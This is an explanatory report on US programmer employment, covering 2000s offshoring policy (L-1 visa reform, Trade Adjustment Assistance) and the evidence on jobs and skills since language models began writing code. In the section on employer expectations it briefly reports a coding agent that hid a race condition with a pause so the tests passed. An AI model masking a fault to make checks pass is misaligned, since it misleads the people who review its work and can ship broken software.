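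The number of graduates fell later, because most degrees take about four years. American universities of all kinds awarded more than 57,000 computer science degrees in 2004, mostly to students who had enrolled around the end of the boom. These graduates looked for work while programming jobs were still near their low point. In 2006–07, doctorate-granting departments awarded 8,021 degrees, about 6,000 (43 percent) fewer than three years earlier.

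Jay Vegso, who managed the association's data, told eWEEK that these departments had been good predictors of what happened elsewhere. If degrees everywhere fell by 43 percent, employers had about 25,000 fewer graduates a year to choose from. This was less than 1 percent of the around 3 million information technology workers, so the drop would have taken several years to make much difference to the total supply of developers. It mattered much more to companies that hired beginners, because they would have lost almost half of their usual candidates. Some could have hired graduates in other subjects or workers from abroad.

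The decline probably had more to do with the job market as a whole than with offshoring. Vegso thought it was foreseeable after the recession and slow job growth of the early 2000s. Computer science degrees had gone through a similar cycle before there was much offshoring. They nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 1986, to more than 42,000, then fell to around 25,000 a year in the 1990s.

Enrolment later recovered while companies were still sending software work to India, which also suggests that offshoring was not decisive. Zweben's *Computing Degree and Enrollment Trends* reported that enrolment per department rose by 6.2 percent in 2007–08, the first increase in six years. The Computing Research Association's *Generation CS* (2017) reported that the number of majors at doctorate-granting departments had more than tripled since 2006.

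Students who avoided computer science in 2003 because of the headlines may have made a mistake. They would have graduated in about 2007, after several years of growth in software engineering jobs and with fewer classmates competing for them.

### The argument over Mankiw

In February 2004 Gregory Mankiw, the chairman of President Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, called offshore outsourcing "just a new way of doing international trade" and "a good thing". He argued that it would make the American economy more efficient and free workers to eventually move into better jobs.

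Offshoring was already a bitter election-year issue. John Kerry, the leading candidate for the Democratic nomination, was attacking "Benedict Arnold" companies and chief executives, a reference to the American general who defected to the British. According to Lohr, 30 bills in 20 states would have restricted the use of offshore contractors for state and local government work. Indiana had already withdrawn from a $15 million contract with an Indian company, and the US Senate had passed a bill against using offshore workers for some government jobs. These measures might have protected people working on public contracts, but not the programmers at Siemens or J.P. Morgan Chase.

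Mankiw's claim was about the whole economy in the long run, so the losses of individual programmers do not refute it. Most economists agreed with him that the country gained overall, mainly through lower prices, though some critics said the savings went to shareholders as dividends. But even if Mankiw was right about the overall gain, a programmer in his fifties might retire before benefiting from it. The case for free trade is much easier to accept if some of the gains go to the people who lose their jobs, and the main federal programme for doing this excluded programmers at the time.

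Ronil Hira, a public policy professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, gave one reason programmers lacked powerful allies. In the mid-1980s the American semiconductor industry lost $4 billion and cut 50,000 jobs, so companies and workers both wanted the government to act. In 2004 the companies moving jobs overseas were profitable and mostly gaining market share, so only the workers needed help.

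### The L-1 Visa Reform Act

Congress responded to the complaints about visas with the L-1 Visa Reform Act, passed in late 2004. The Act did not limit the number of L-1 workers, although Representative Rosa DeLauro had proposed a limit of 35,000 a year in July 2003. From June 2005, it barred workers admitted to America for their specialised knowledge from working mainly at another company's office if that company controlled their work or if the arrangement was essentially a supply of labour.

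The L-1 Visa Reform Act was aimed at cases like the one at Siemens, but it changed less than it seemed to. According to *L-1 Visa Reform Act of 2004* (2004), a law firm's summary, Congress had considered much harsher bills but ended up writing existing doctrine into law. The arrangement at Siemens had very likely broken the old rules too, so stricter enforcement might have done more than a new statute. An Indian supplier could still send staff to a client's office if it supervised them and the work used their specialised knowledge of the supplier's methods or products.

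The act also restored a requirement that all such workers spend at least a year with the company abroad before the transfer. Some large employers had been able to transfer people after six months. The longer wait would have made it harder to hire someone, train them for a week and send them to America. The Congressional Research Service (2006) notes that employers also had to pay a new $500 anti-fraud fee for each L-1 or H-1B petition. The fee was too small to change many decisions, since the difference between the average Siemens salary and the $36,000 that Tata paid came to $750 a week.

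The meaning of "specialized knowledge" remained unclear. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2006), the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, reported that Congress would have to redefine the visa category to deal with some of its weaknesses. The office reviewed the visa again in *Implementation of L-1 Visa Regulations* (2013). Officials who decided on applications told the office's investigators that the definition was "constantly changing" and "unquantifiable", according to *L1 Visa Program DHS Report Cites Challenges in Adjudication* by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

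It is hard to find any programmer whose job the act saved. The same package of laws also let employers hire up to 20,000 H-1B workers a year beyond the cap of 65,000, provided those workers had a master's degree or higher from an American university, as WilmerHale's *President Signs L-1 Visa and H-1B Visa Reform Act of 2004* explains. A company could also follow all the new rules and still move the work to India.

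### When software became an "article"

Trade adjustment assistance is the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for retraining and provided income support during the training once unemployment benefits had run out. A group of laid-off workers first had to ask the Labor Department to certify that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Under the law at the time, they also had to have produced an "article".

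The department decided that programmers had not, and in early 2003 it turned down former employees of Electronic Data Systems in Ohio and IBM in New Jersey on these grounds. Fusco, who could have qualified if he had packed car parts in boxes, joined a class action against the department.

The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Former Employees of Computer Sciences Corporation v. United States Secretary of Labor* (2006) shows how long one of these disputes lasted. Programmers in Connecticut who had worked on financial software applied in September 2003. The Department of Labor rejected their application in October, saying they had not produced an article. In February 2004 it accepted that they had produced software, but said that the company had neither moved production abroad nor imported competing software. After the programmers went to court, the department refused again, partly because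 the software was still stored and copied in the United States. The court told it to find out whether the coding had moved to India. In August 2005 the department returned to its first argument, that software was not an article.

In January 2006 the court ordered the department to explain why not. In March the department gave in and agreed to treat software as an article if it would have counted as one on a disk or another physical medium, however the company delivered it. The programmers became eligible 30 months after they had applied. By then, most professionals who had lost jobs in 2003 or 2004 were already working again, so retraining came too late to be much use to many of them. Network Computing's *Feds Relent, Give Benefits To Programmers Who Lose Jobs To Offshoring* reported that the decision covered four employees.

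The new policy could help other programmers, but it still excluded services. The Ohio group qualified because its members had spent much of their time writing new software and major enhancements. Someone who had mainly answered users' questions or kept an old system running might not have qualified, although that work was moving to India too.

Congress removed the distinction in 2009. According to GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2012), the new law covered service workers and applied whichever country the work had moved to. The old rules on moving production had covered only certain countries, mainly those with American free trade agreements. India had no such agreement, so programmers whose work went there also had to show that imports had increased.

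Petitions rose from 516 in one quarter to 1,706 in the next. The U.S. Department of Labor took an average of 153 days to decide on them, nearly four times the legal limit, though it later became much faster. In the 2010 fiscal year, it approved more than 800 petitions because companies had moved services abroad or bought them there. These petitions covered services of all kinds, and it is unclear how many programmers benefited.

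More than 107,000 people took part under the 2009 rules, and about half of them enrolled in training. They could get up to 130 weeks of income support, enough time for a fairly long course. State officials thought the changes had helped, but GAO could not establish whether participants got better jobs. In September 2011 nearly two-thirds were still in the programme, and information on the others was often missing.

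For older programmers, the most useful part of Trade Adjustment Assistance might have been wage insurance, a payment to people aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) gives the later terms, under which the insurance paid half the difference between the old and new wage, up to $10,000 over two years. If a programmer's pay fell from $65,000, Fusco's salary at IBM, to $45,000, the loss over two years would be $40,000, and the insurance would replace a quarter of it because of the cap. Unlike training, it did not depend on guessing which jobs would still exist after the course. But an income limit must have excluded some of the better-paid programmers.

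Service workers lost access to the programme for eight months in 2011, when the expanded rules expired, and again in July 2021. The 2021 change made more than 40,000 workers ineligible, most of them in services, according to *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), a fact sheet on the programme. A year later the whole programme closed to new applicants, including factory workers. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that it was still closed in December 2025. In March 2026, a group of 29 House Democrats introduced a bill to revive the programme, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

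## What has happened to programmers' employment since language models began to write code?

More Americans work as software developers now than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But companies are hiring fewer than half as many software engineers as they did that year, and employment has fallen among the youngest workers in the jobs where AI can do the most. AI is probably one cause, though interest rates rose and a pandemic hiring boom ended at about the same time.

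### Why the headlines conflict

Rogelberg (2025), in *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted*, reported that the United States had fewer computer programmers than at any time since 1980. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, counted a record 2.5 million software developers, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Both can be true because government surveys count programmers as a separate occupation, much smaller than software developers.

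The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 422,000 full-time programmers in 2022, 375,000 in 2023, 325,000 in 2024 and 352,000 in 2025, so the headlines about 1980 appeared close to the low point. Some of the fall and recovery may be sampling noise. The number fell by 17 percent from 2022 to 2025, compared with 29 percent in the three years after 2000. Programmer jobs had been disappearing for two decades before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain most of the decline since the dot-com boom.

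There were 70,000 fewer full-time programmers in 2025 than in 2022. Some of them may have become developers, or just been given the title, but even if all of them had, they would account for less than a fifth of the 400,000.

The totals also depend on who answers the survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* puts the number of developers at 1.7 million in 2025, about 800,000 below Bessen's figure for February 2026. The Bureau's count relies mainly on employers, while Bessen's figure is monthly and so presumably comes from the household survey. Someone who tells an interviewer they are a software developer may be listed by their employer as a web developer or a systems analyst. The gap is proportionally wider for programmers. In 2024 the household survey found 325,000 working full-time, while the employer-based count was 121,200.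 Either source can show a trend, but comparing a figure from one with a figure from the other would show a large rise or fall that didn't happen.

The Bureau still expects the number of developers to grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, over three times the rate for all occupations. Rogelberg cites the Bureau's earlier projection of 17 percent growth between 2023 and 2033.

### Growing, but more slowly

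In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), the Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto avoided the problem of job titles by combining all the occupations in which programming is an important skill. Their "coders" include programmers, developers, web developers, database and network administrators, and some scientists, and make up 3.7 percent of American workers, or about 5.7 million people. Crane and Soto found that the number of coders grew by 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT and by about 1 percent a year afterwards.

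A slowdown could simply mean that coders work in industries that stopped growing. To test this, Crane and Soto calculated how fast the number of coders would have grown if coders had kept the same share of jobs in every industry:

expected growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

Here *s* is the share of all coders who work in an industry, and *g* is the growth of that industry's other employment. Suppose 40 percent of coders work in an industry that grows by 5 percent, and 60 percent work in one that grows by 1 percent. The expected growth in the number of coders is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1, or 2.6 percent. If the number grows by only 1 percent, something specific to coders must explain the shortfall of 1.6 percentage points.

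Relative to this benchmark, coder employment grew 3.2 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT than before. Over three years, that is a shortfall of roughly 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many people who would have been coders found other work, sometimes in jobs that now involve more coding, and the estimate excludes any jobs that AI created elsewhere by making the economy more productive.

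Several checks supported the estimate. Crane and Soto found no clear change after 2022 in the occupations least exposed to AI, and the results for coders were similar when they excluded either the pandemic or software developers. But when they made the group of occupations about a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant, although nearly all still pointed to a slowdown.

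The timing is also uncertain. The shortfall in Crane and Soto's graph becomes large only in mid-2024, which would make sense if companies needed time to see what the models could do. A formal test put the change in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto suspect that the test detected the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI.

Their results also make the record number of developers less impressive. Bessen's figures imply that the number of developers has grown by 5 or 6 percent a year since late 2022. If the total number of coders grew by only 1 percent a year, it rose by about 190,000 in the same period, so the other coding occupations must have lost around 200,000 jobs. This calculation is rough and combines two sets of figures that do not quite match, but it suggests that many of the new developers replaced other coders or used to have a different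 title.

Bessen attributes the growth to rising demand for software. He estimates that output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, while total software output grew by about 9.3 percent a year. If output grows by 9.3 percent and each developer produces 6 percent more, companies need about 3 percent more developers. Wright measured the same output effect for offshoring in manufacturing. Bessen calls the recent productivity figures only suggestive because they cover three years. They also depend on the count of developers, so any error in that count affects the productivity estimates.

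Bessen is probably right that AI has not reduced the total number of developers so far. This is consistent with Crane and Soto, because an occupation can grow and still have hundreds of thousands fewer jobs than it would have had otherwise.

### Openings and hiring up to late 2026

Job advertisements respond faster than employment. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), vacancies for software developers more than doubled in the boom that peaked in 2022, then fell to about a third below their level of February 2020. No other field had such a large boom and bust.

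Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that American job advertisements for software developers began to recover around February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code. Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. By June 2026 advertisements for software developers had risen by almost 15 percent, while advertisements for all jobs had fallen by 7 percent. Software advertisements were still 27.5 percent below their level before the pandemic. The Hiring Lab thought the timing was too striking to ignore, but some rebound was likely anyway because advertisements had fallen so low.

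Software's share of job advertisements rose in most of the large economies the Hiring Lab examined, but not in Germany or France. Employers there could use the same models, so the models alone cannot explain the American recovery. The Hiring Lab suggests that companies in English-speaking countries may have adopted coding agents earlier.

More recent figures are less encouraging. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026), who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, tracked openings at more than 9,000 technology companies around the world. Engineering openings grew by 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but by only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer in November than in March. Across all industries in the United States, however, job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, the most in over two years, according to Indianapolis Business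 Journal's *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years* (2026).

Hiring looks worse than job advertisements suggest. Rachitsky reports that the number of software engineers hired by American companies has fallen every year since its 2022 peak, from 239,000 to about 113,000 in the year to April 2026. Between January 2024 and late 2026, engineering openings rose by 44 percent while hiring fell by 17 percent.

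Rachitsky thinks companies are finding it harder to get good engineers. Another possibility is that they are less serious about filling the jobs they advertise. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling. If that is common, the rise in advertisements overstates the growth in demand, and hiring is the better measure.

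Few of the advertised software jobs are for beginners. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) classified 4.5 percent of software development advertisements in early 2026 as entry-level, compared with 46 percent across all occupations. It classified 69.3 percent of the software advertisements as senior. Senior jobs made up 71 percent of the increase in software advertisements in the year to May 2026.

Entry-level advertisements were already rare in technology before language models could write much code, so AI alone does not explain why their share is only 4.5 percent. That share fell by just over one percentage point between 2019 and 2025, while the share for mid-level jobs, which ask for two to four years' experience, fell by 7.7 points. The entry-level fall still matters, because a drop from about 5.5 percent would be a loss of almost a fifth. As in 2004, advertisements also leave out the beginners whom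 companies recruit on campus.

### Workers aged 22 to 25

Payroll records are better evidence about the young because they cover people who have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at companies that stayed in the data throughout.

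They ranked occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, and divided them into five groups. Exposure doesn't measure whether anyone has lost a job. Their main ratings came from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which assessed the tasks in each occupation.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations had at the start, they had 89 at the end, and would have had 110 if they had grown as fast as the less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that employment is 19 percent below where it would otherwise have been, which is the difference between 89 and 110 as a share of 110.

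Almost half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in other jobs, so exposed occupations did not lose 19 percent of their young workers. The gap has widened, though, from 15 percent on the same measure in July 2025.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Young workers are less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total. Across all ages, employment rose by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6 percent overall.

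The 19 percent estimate covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, not just software development. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list software development among the occupations where employment of early-career workers has declined substantially. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall in young developers' employment at 20 percent, which would be worse than the 11 percent fall among young workers in exposed occupations generally. The estimated gap hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations, so young developers are not the only ones affected.

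After ChatGPT's release, the base pay of young developers who had jobs grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay, although the difference later shrank. Young developers may have become more valuable to employers, or companies may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average pay of those who remained even if nobody got a raise.

Large companies are overrepresented among ADP's clients, and the main sample leaves out new businesses, which might be hiring some of the young people whom established companies aren't hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2 points in the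 government survey.

The disagreement between the ADP data and the government survey matters less for developers, because it comes mostly from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which employ at least half of all developers, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 points in the government survey. The government figure has a wide margin of error, from 7 to 35 points, but it supports the view that young people in this kind of work have fallen behind.

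### Slower hiring and misleading layoffs

Companies have reduced the number of young workers mostly by hiring fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022 at least as much in jobs exposed to AI as in the least exposed jobs, while hiring rates in the two groups diverged.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job advertisements to study companies that adopted AI, and came to a similar conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, quote the study's finding of "slower hiring rather than increased separations". Such comparisons have the same weakness as the earlier ones between companies with and without offices in India, because a company that adopts AI may already have planned to employ fewer beginners.

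Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite evidence of dismissals, though they call it only suggestive. A 2026 study of unemployment insurance claims in California by Hyman and colleagues found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that companies often credit AI with layoffs that have other causes. They examined several well-known cases from 2026:

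- Block, the company behind Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs in February, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. One of its data scientists said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
- Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April, and its chief executive mainly cited AI. The company had lost money every full year since 2017, and an activist investor was demanding cuts. About 150 of the jobs were in a single division, augmented reality, and covered many kinds of work. Cuts due to AI would more likely have hit programmers across the company.
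- Intuit, which makes accounting software, announced 3,000 cuts in May, along with deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists connected the two, but the chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 59 percent of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was better received than citing financial trouble.

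Official filings also show little evidence of layoffs caused by AI. New York requires companies to report mass layoffs, and in March 2025 it added a box for them to tick if AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked the box, for 46 of the about 25,000 workers who had lost their jobs.

I would not take the 46 literally. A company that boasts about AI to investors may not want to tell a state labour department that software replaced its staff. The main effect also doesn't appear on the form, since a company that stops recruiting graduates has no layoffs to report.

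Another survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite is harder to fit with their argument. Of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, only 2 percent had made large job cuts because of AI they had put to use, but 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about what AI can do. They may be right, but someone who loses a job because an executive overestimated AI has still lost it because of AI. Similarly, Crane and Soto argue that a company may stop hiring before AI has made anyone more productive if it expects to need fewer people soon and dismissing them is expensive.

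Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that AI did not cause most of the layoffs companies blamed on it. They have less reason to dismiss AI's effect on employment, and they say that layoffs are the wrong place to look for that effect.

### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the first version of their study in August 2025, critics objected immediately, according to Fortune (2026). An obvious objection is that a lot changed in 2022 besides AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and higher rates made it more expensive for technology companies to grow with borrowed money.

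Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the decline by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to them. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth without the adjustment, and by 17.8 with it. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, such as construction, so it may miss what higher rates did to software companies. The timing is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because the gap continued to widen after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

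Over-hiring during the pandemic is a more serious rival. Crane and Soto compared annual employment growth in three periods:

| | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.62% | 0.67% | 0.83% |
| Industries with many coders | 3.78% | 4.66% | −1.00% |
| Computer systems design | 3.25% | 3.87% | −1.25% |
| Software publishers | 8.79% | 10.42% | 0.05% |

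The industries that employ many coders grew quickly during the pandemic, then stopped growing or shrank. The fall was much milder than after the dot-com crash, when employment in computer systems design shrank by 5.7 percent a year. Crane and Soto found that by 2025 these industries had about as many workers as their earlier growth would predict, which is consistent with a correction after over-hiring. In CIO Dive, Indeed's Laura Ullrich attributed the hiring slump partly to overstaffing after the pandemic and partly to AI.

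But over-hiring by whole industries cannot explain why coders lost ground to colleagues in the same industries. Over-hiring of coders in particular could explain it, but two findings count against this. By late 2022 the number of coders had only returned to its pre-pandemic trend. And after adjusting for industry growth, the slowdown was nearly as large where fewer than one worker in ten was a coder (3.0 points a year) as where coders were more common (3.6 points). Over-hiring at technology companies should have produced a bigger difference.

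The comparison also weakens an explanation based on tax. From 2022, companies had to spread the tax deduction for software development over several years instead of taking it all at once, which made developers more expensive. This change should have mattered most in the industries with the most coders.

The pandemic also affected the young workers in the ADP data. Their employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 came afterwards and left young workers' relative employment in exposed jobs well below its 2018 and 2019 level.

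### Education and remote work

Education is the biggest problem for the claim that AI caused the young workers' gap. Exposed jobs usually require a degree, so anything that made recent graduates less employable, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrank from 18 points to 9. In their other sample, it shrank from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant.

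It is unclear whether to adjust for education. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses, then graduates' jobs are the ones it would affect, and the adjustment would remove part of the effect being measured. The true figure could be anywhere between the two estimates.

Remote work might also explain part of the gap, since beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the ADP data and still found a link. They think the results differ because the datasets do, but the disagreement is unresolved.

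Some of the best evidence that AI has affected employment comes from differences in how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly have AI do the task from those in which they mostly work on it together. Young people's employment fell in the first group but not in the second. Neither interest rates nor poor schooling would obviously produce that pattern. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen nevertheless call their results descriptive and say that they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

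### Could it be offshoring again?

The jobs that AI does best can often be done by people in another country, so a company that stopped hiring junior developers in Ohio might have done so because it uses Claude or because it opened an office in Bangalore.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined jobs that people cannot do from home, and so cannot easily do from abroad. Among these jobs, young people's employment still grew more slowly in the occupations exposed to AI, which include bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks. The researchers conclude that outsourcing and remote work cannot be the only explanation for their results.

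That is reasonable for exposed occupations as a whole, but it may not hold for developers, because AI could be reducing the number of young receptionists while offshoring reduces the number of young developers. Crane and Soto's method does not separate the two causes either. If a bank moves 50 programming jobs to India and keeps its American tellers and loan officers, coders become a smaller share of its American staff, which is the same result their calculation would give if AI had eliminated those jobs.

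The technology workers who lost their jobs to offshoring were mostly older, whereas now young workers have fallen behind. But offshoring probably also reduced the number of entry-level jobs, so the ages of the people affected do not settle the question.

The timing of the slowdown fits AI somewhat better than offshoring. Indian suppliers had competed for American software work for more than two decades, yet the number of coders grew by almost 5 percent a year in the years before ChatGPT. For offshoring to explain the slowdown, it would have had to accelerate sharply after 2022. That is possible, since many companies learned during the pandemic to manage people they never met, but neither study measured how much coding work went abroad.

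## What do employers now expect of programmers who work with AI?

Employers increasingly expect programmers to tell a coding agent what to build, check the code it writes and take responsibility for the result. Since 2022 they have also asked for more experience, although a weak job market may explain part of that. It is unclear where future programmers will get this experience if agents do the simple work that beginners used to learn from.

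### One feature request

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers change the delivery address after they have placed an order. Without AI, a programmer might need two or three days for this and would spend much of that time writing code. With a coding agent, the programmer mostly plans and checks. *Waypoint* (2026) describes tools that divide the planning into three documents: a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks. The programmer reviews each document before the agent writes the next. The work might then divide like this:

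| Step | The agent | The programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Drafts rules from the request | Settles how late customers can change the address and who pays for a longer delivery |
| Technical plan | Reads the existing code and proposes changes | Checks that the plan covers the warehouse and the tax calculation |
| Task list | Splits the plan into small changes | Decides which changes to release first |
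| Code | Writes and runs it, and corrects errors | Steps in if the agent gets stuck |
| Tests | Writes and runs them | Decides what they have to prove |
| Review | Looks for obvious mistakes | Reads the risky parts |
| Release | Prepares it and watches for errors | Approves it and answers for lost parcels |

The specification needs the most human judgement. If an online shop lets customers redirect parcels after ordering, a thief with a stolen card could order something to the card owner's address, which looks legitimate, and then redirect it. An agent may well point this out, but someone at the shop has to decide how much fraud to accept so that honest customers can redirect their parcels.

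Testing is harder than it looks because a program's result can depend on which of two actions finishes first, a problem programmers call a race condition. For example, a customer might save a new address just as the warehouse prints the label. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by Microsoft executives Russinovich and Hanselman, describes an agent that tried to fix a race condition by adding a short pause to the program. The pause only hid the fault, but a beginner might have accepted it once the tests passed.

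Programmers also have agents do some of the checking. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) handed over more of the code review to agents than of any other kind of supervision. One said that agents had caught the obvious mistakes before a change reached human review. But some developers kept part of the supervision themselves because they wanted to keep understanding their own software.

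Experienced developers seem to check agents' work more carefully. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written changes that software projects had accepted. The projects' core developers reviewed these changes in more depth, while peripheral contributors tended to accept them before the checks were complete.

The division of work between developers and AI agents is changing quickly. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) did not use agents for complex tasks or core business logic. By June 2026, a developer who blogs as "the human in the loop" reported in *LLMs are eroding my software engineering career* (2026) that agents fixed 90 percent of bugs on the first attempt, including some that would once have taken two days. The developer's employer still expected engineers to review and own every line that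 went into use.

Programmers who work with AI write code faster, but the amount of software they finish has not increased nearly as much. *The State of AI and Software Engineering* (Aslanyan, 2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 developers in which commits, or saved changes to the code, rose by 180 percent but releases rose by only 30 percent. Each release therefore took more than twice as many commits as before. Agents may simply save their work more often, but the figures also fit the idea that deciding and checking now delay the work more than writing code does. Results also vary widely between employers. A McKinsey study from August 2026, cited in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), found that 25 percent of organisations had at least a twofold improvement, while 30 percent had become less productive.

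### More experience for the same job title

*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) analysed almost all American online job advertisements for software developers. In the third quarter of 2022, employers asked for an average of 5.30 years of experience. A year later they asked for 5.64 years, about four months more.

An average like this can rise because employers ask for more experience under the same job titles or because a larger share of advertisements is for senior jobs. Suppose half of all advertisements are for software engineers with 4 years' experience and half are for principal engineers with 8, which gives an average of 6. The average rises to 6.5 if employers start asking software engineers for 5 years, or if the requirements stay the same but five-eighths of the advertisements are now for principal engineers. Westby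 and colleagues recalculated the average using the old mix of job titles and found that nearly all of the increase came from employers asking for more experience under the same titles.

In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior vacancies also fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones. This is partly the same finding, because Westby and colleagues counted a job as junior if it required three years' experience or less. An employer that raised its requirement from three years to four turned a junior vacancy into a senior one without changing the job.

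It is less clear that AI caused these changes. They came before coding agents were widely used, and earlier research cited by Westby and colleagues found that employers ask for more when the job market is weak. Mechanical engineers saw no similar shift, but they had not been through the same hiring boom and bust. A better sign that AI mattered is that junior vacancies fell further in software development than in other computing jobs.

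According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience requirements have tightened amid the tech hiring freeze* (2025), the share of American technology job advertisements asking for at least five years' experience rose from 37 percent in the second quarter of 2022 to 42 percent three years later. Indeed's Laura Ullrich told Fortune (2026) that companies might be spending less on staff to pay for AI investment, or AI might be doing entry-level work, and that the two were really hard to separate.

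### Which skills they want

Employers advertised fewer junior jobs even for programmers who could build AI systems. Westby and colleagues found that junior vacancies asking for skills such as machine learning fell by 46 percent between October 2022 and October 2024, from 1,915 to 1,029, while senior ones fell by 9 percent. Demand may have changed since then. Indeed Hiring Lab found that jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent of the growth in software advertisements in the year to May 2026, and Indeed's chief economist told Fortune that AI software developers were earning a premium.

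Westby and colleagues also concluded that the remaining junior jobs had shifted towards communication, problem solving and attention to detail, but the evidence for this is weak. They extended each skill's trend from the year before ChatGPT in a straight line and compared this projection with the actual figure for November 2023. The projection for interpersonal communication had fallen to zero, so any demand counted as an increase. Problem solving was only 3.6 percentage points above its projection, and attention to detail only 2.0 points.

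Interviews and discussions give a better idea of what employers want, though the groups are small. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two round tables of researchers and practitioners in New York and Singapore. A main conclusion was that verification and validation (checking that software works and does what its users need) matters more as agents take over the coding. Senior developers interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) disagreed about how AI would change what they expected of juniors, but several stressed non-technical skills. One insisted that juniors should be competent without AI and able to explain their work clearly. Managers already wanted good communicators before offshoring, so the emphasis on checking is the newer demand.

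### Whom companies actually hire

Job advertisements don't show whom employers actually hire. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied hiring at 5,414 multinational firms that kept their code on GitHub, a Microsoft service. In January 2023 GitHub began selling these firms Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A large firm usually needs its legal, security and purchasing staff to approve new software, which is easiest when they are already reviewing the GitHub contract. The review dates were set before Copilot existed, so they should have been unrelated to a firm's hiring plans. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still awaiting review, and Raymond and Dillon used this difference to estimate Copilot's effect on hiring.

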